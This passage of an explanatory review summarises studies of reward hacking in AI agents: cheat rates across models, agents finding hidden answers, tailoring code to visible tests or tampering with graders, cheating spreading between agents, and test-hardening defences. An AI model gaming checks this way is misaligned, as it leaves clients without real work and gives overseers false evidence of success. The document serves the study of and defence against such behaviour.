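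Gao and colleagues found that true quality also rises and then falls in reinforcement learning, where developers repeatedly adjust a model to increase its reward. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same effect. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalizing divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

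Aouad and colleagues approximated an ideal form of training by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, and the peak again grew roughly in line with √log M. Reweighting can't produce an answer that wasn't in the sample, but a trained model can, so the approximation leaves out an important part of real training.

Neither the N-fold cap nor the protection from the computation that sampling requires carries over to training. With best-of-N, each additional nat of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many draws, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion draws per answer. Training avoids the need for these draws, as it does for quantilizers, so the barrier argument can no longer rely on them.

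Independent sampling also poorly models an agent that sees its score and tries again. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify a filter's mistakes more than independent sampling does, but they did not test this. An agent that can alter its own tests may be able to get a perfect score by changing them, without relying on a lucky sample.

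## AI agents that pass the test by cheating

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring output, but many AI agents only have to reach a pass mark. A coding agent typically writes a program, runs a set of automated tests and stops when they all pass. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, every passing submission earns the same reward, so the designers have in effect asked the agent to satisfice. The computational argument for safety assumes that the acceptable solution requiring the least computation is also harmless. Experiments with cheating agents test this assumption.

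### Why cheating can be cheaper

An agent can pass a test without doing the task by finding the answers, tailoring its output to the particular checks, inventing intermediate results or interfering with the grading. Researchers call all of these reward hacking.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task takes 10 steps and passes the test 90% of the time, so an agent that retries until it passes needs about 11 steps on average. A cheat takes 20 steps to find and always passes. An agent that picks the method with the fewest steps on average will work honestly. On a harder version of the task, an honest attempt takes 20 steps and passes 40% of the time, for an average of 50 steps. The cheat still takes 20, because it doesn't involve solving the problem. The same agent will now cheat, although neither its goal nor the available cheats have changed.

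### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of work: processing data, tracing faults in log files, speeding up programs and rebuilding data sets from fragments. Every task could be solved honestly, but the setup also left shortcuts open, as many public benchmarks do. The instructions didn't mention cheating. Software logged each agent's actions and flagged cheating whether or not the final answer was correct.

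Each task came in a standard and a hard version. The hard version had up to ten times as much data and tighter limits on time and memory. These are the rates of cheating for six of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

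All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks, where the median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. This fits the explanation that models cheat more when the honest solution takes more work, though the hard tasks also contained more decoy files, which may have created more opportunities to cheat. The two Claude models that never cheated on standard tasks cheated on some hard ones, but these increases are too small to be statistically significant on their own. A model that cheats 1.3% of the time could still have shown no cheating in this number of standard runs.

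The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. R1-Zero cheated far more often in all four kinds of work. Thaman treats this as strong evidence about the whole training process, not about reinforcement learning alone, because the models' training also differed in other ways.

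Agents also worked through chains of up to seven dependent steps. Cheating rose moderately as chains grew to four steps, then sharply at five. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. An honest agent therefore can't tell whether it has reached the threshold, which makes honest work less attractive.

Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, often about efficiency. One justification was that the plan was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

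### Changing the two costs separately

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues varied how hard it was to play simple games honestly and how hard it was to cheat. They made three puzzles harder, including the word game Wordle, where they cut the guesses from six to two. Cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. When they kept the game the same but hid the answer deeper in the agent's files, cheating fell. Two of the five models read the answer in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it.

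Results on more realistic tasks are similar. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed forbidden solutions and tests within reach of agents working on 89 programming and computing tasks. Agents cheated more on tasks that took longer to solve honestly. In half of the runs with cheating, the first violation came in the first quarter of the run, so agents often cheated without first making a long honest effort.

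A harder task doesn't always lead to more cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models trained with reinforcement learning cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, probably because the cheats were also harder to carry out. The amount of cheating seems to depend on how hard it is to cheat compared with solving the task.

### Gridworlds: settling for the first reward

The AI Safety Gridworlds, from 2017, are small board-like worlds where the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts nine of these worlds into text for language models. The rewards add up over as many as 50 steps, so the test isn't pass-or-fail. The prompts also don't explain the goal, so a low hidden score doesn't mean the model knowingly broke a rule.

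In one world, a boat is meant to complete laps of a circuit. It earns a reward for entering certain squares in the right direction, but it can also earn this reward by moving back and forth over a single square. Without any training on the task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth and averaged a visible reward of 9 and a hidden score of 13.

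Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximize the visible reward. All four settled on the loop before ever completing a lap, which is much harder to find than a loop of only two squares. The two largest models earned a visible reward of about 22, nearly as much as Qwen earned by completing laps, but their hidden score was close to zero.

In another environment, taking a shortcut carries a penalty. The hidden score always includes the penalty, but the visible reward omits it when no supervisor is present. After training, the better runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures, but the gap between visible reward and hidden score stayed at about 15.

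Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration, showing the model more of its past and adding randomness. None of these solved the problem. A prompt that encouraged exploration only made the model settle on the shortcut later.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), in which one test requires a wrong answer, so no correct program can pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

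Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When lone agents also read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Four of 68 agents cheated when they worked in teams, had an empty record of their teammates' work and didn't read the sentence. Stating the threshold seems to have led many agents to aim for it despite the rule.

Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the team's record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

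Vaid offers two explanations: the label acts as permission, and the cheat shows other agents a method that works. Both probably contribute. The label matters, since the same cheat spread much further when the record marked it as accepted. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, which suggests that an example also makes cheating easier by sparing other agents the search for a method.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each to cheat. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

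### Would a stricter test help?

A stricter test can remove many easy ways to cheat. Thaman restricted access to files, randomized intermediate results, verified individual steps and protected the grader. These changes cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found at least one successful cheat on 22% of the tasks. They then had one AI agent repeatedly attack the tests while another repaired them. On 102 tasks, the repairs cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5, when asked to cheat, from 70% to 12%. Its honest success rate fell only from 93% to 91%. But when it could read the grading code, it still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts after the repairs, down from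 99%.

Stricter tests can also make honest work harder. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks without feedback from the tests.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an agent with limited effort will neglect qualities that its evaluation doesn't measure, if the evaluation partly determines where its effort goes. They also assume that tools can interact in pairs, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose each tool and each pair needs one check, and the designers can run five checks per tool. They can then cover 50 of 55 qualities with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools.

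*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 30 programming projects, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap between the two scores, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, though some of it is probably unfinished or faulty work rather than deliberate cheating.

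### Would a lower threshold help?

The Wordle experiment supports this reply. Winning within six guesses is a lower threshold than winning within two, and most models cheated less when they had more guesses. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cheating fell when larger data sets made honest solutions easier. But it remained common, and 57% of all judgments classified the submitted solution as reward hacking.

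Designers can also let an agent finish by honestly reporting failure. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Vaid's agents could also stop and report the problem, but most of those that had seen a cheat accepted still cheated.

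A lower threshold works only if it makes honest work take less effort than cheating, which can take very little. In one of Thaman's log-file tasks, the honest solution took about eight tool calls, but an agent cheated by finding the answers in two. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help a client who needs the difficult task done.

### Is the test at fault, or satisficing?

None of these experiments shows that satisficers cheat more than maximizers would. When the reward is pass or fail, both accept the same submissions, because no score is higher than a pass. Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents more search steps didn't reliably close the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and sometimes widened it. So replacing a satisficer with a maximizer would not fix a bad test.

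The way a test scores cheating can greatly change its result. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable for measuring anything as long as the higher estimate.

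But an accurate test isn't always enough. In one of the gridworlds, the visible reward and the hidden score were identical, and the agent had to reach a goal without falling into the water. The agent lost a point for each step, so drowning early scored better than wandering without finding the goal. The three smaller models learned to walk into the water, although reaching the goal would have scored far higher. Only one run of the largest model came close to the best possible score.

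Cheating also depends on the agent. When agents could see a cheat that the test would accept, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated. Instructions can also restrain an agent if the designers know what to forbid. In Roth and colleagues' study of 89 computing tasks, five models cheated at rates of 23% to 48% without a warning. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to between 12% and 25% for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often than it had without the request. Naming the forbidden folder cut the rate to between 0% and 5% for those four models and to 16% for Gemini.

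A model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat often on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models, including Claude Opus 5, on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% of the tasks in the other benchmark. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the study of computing tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.
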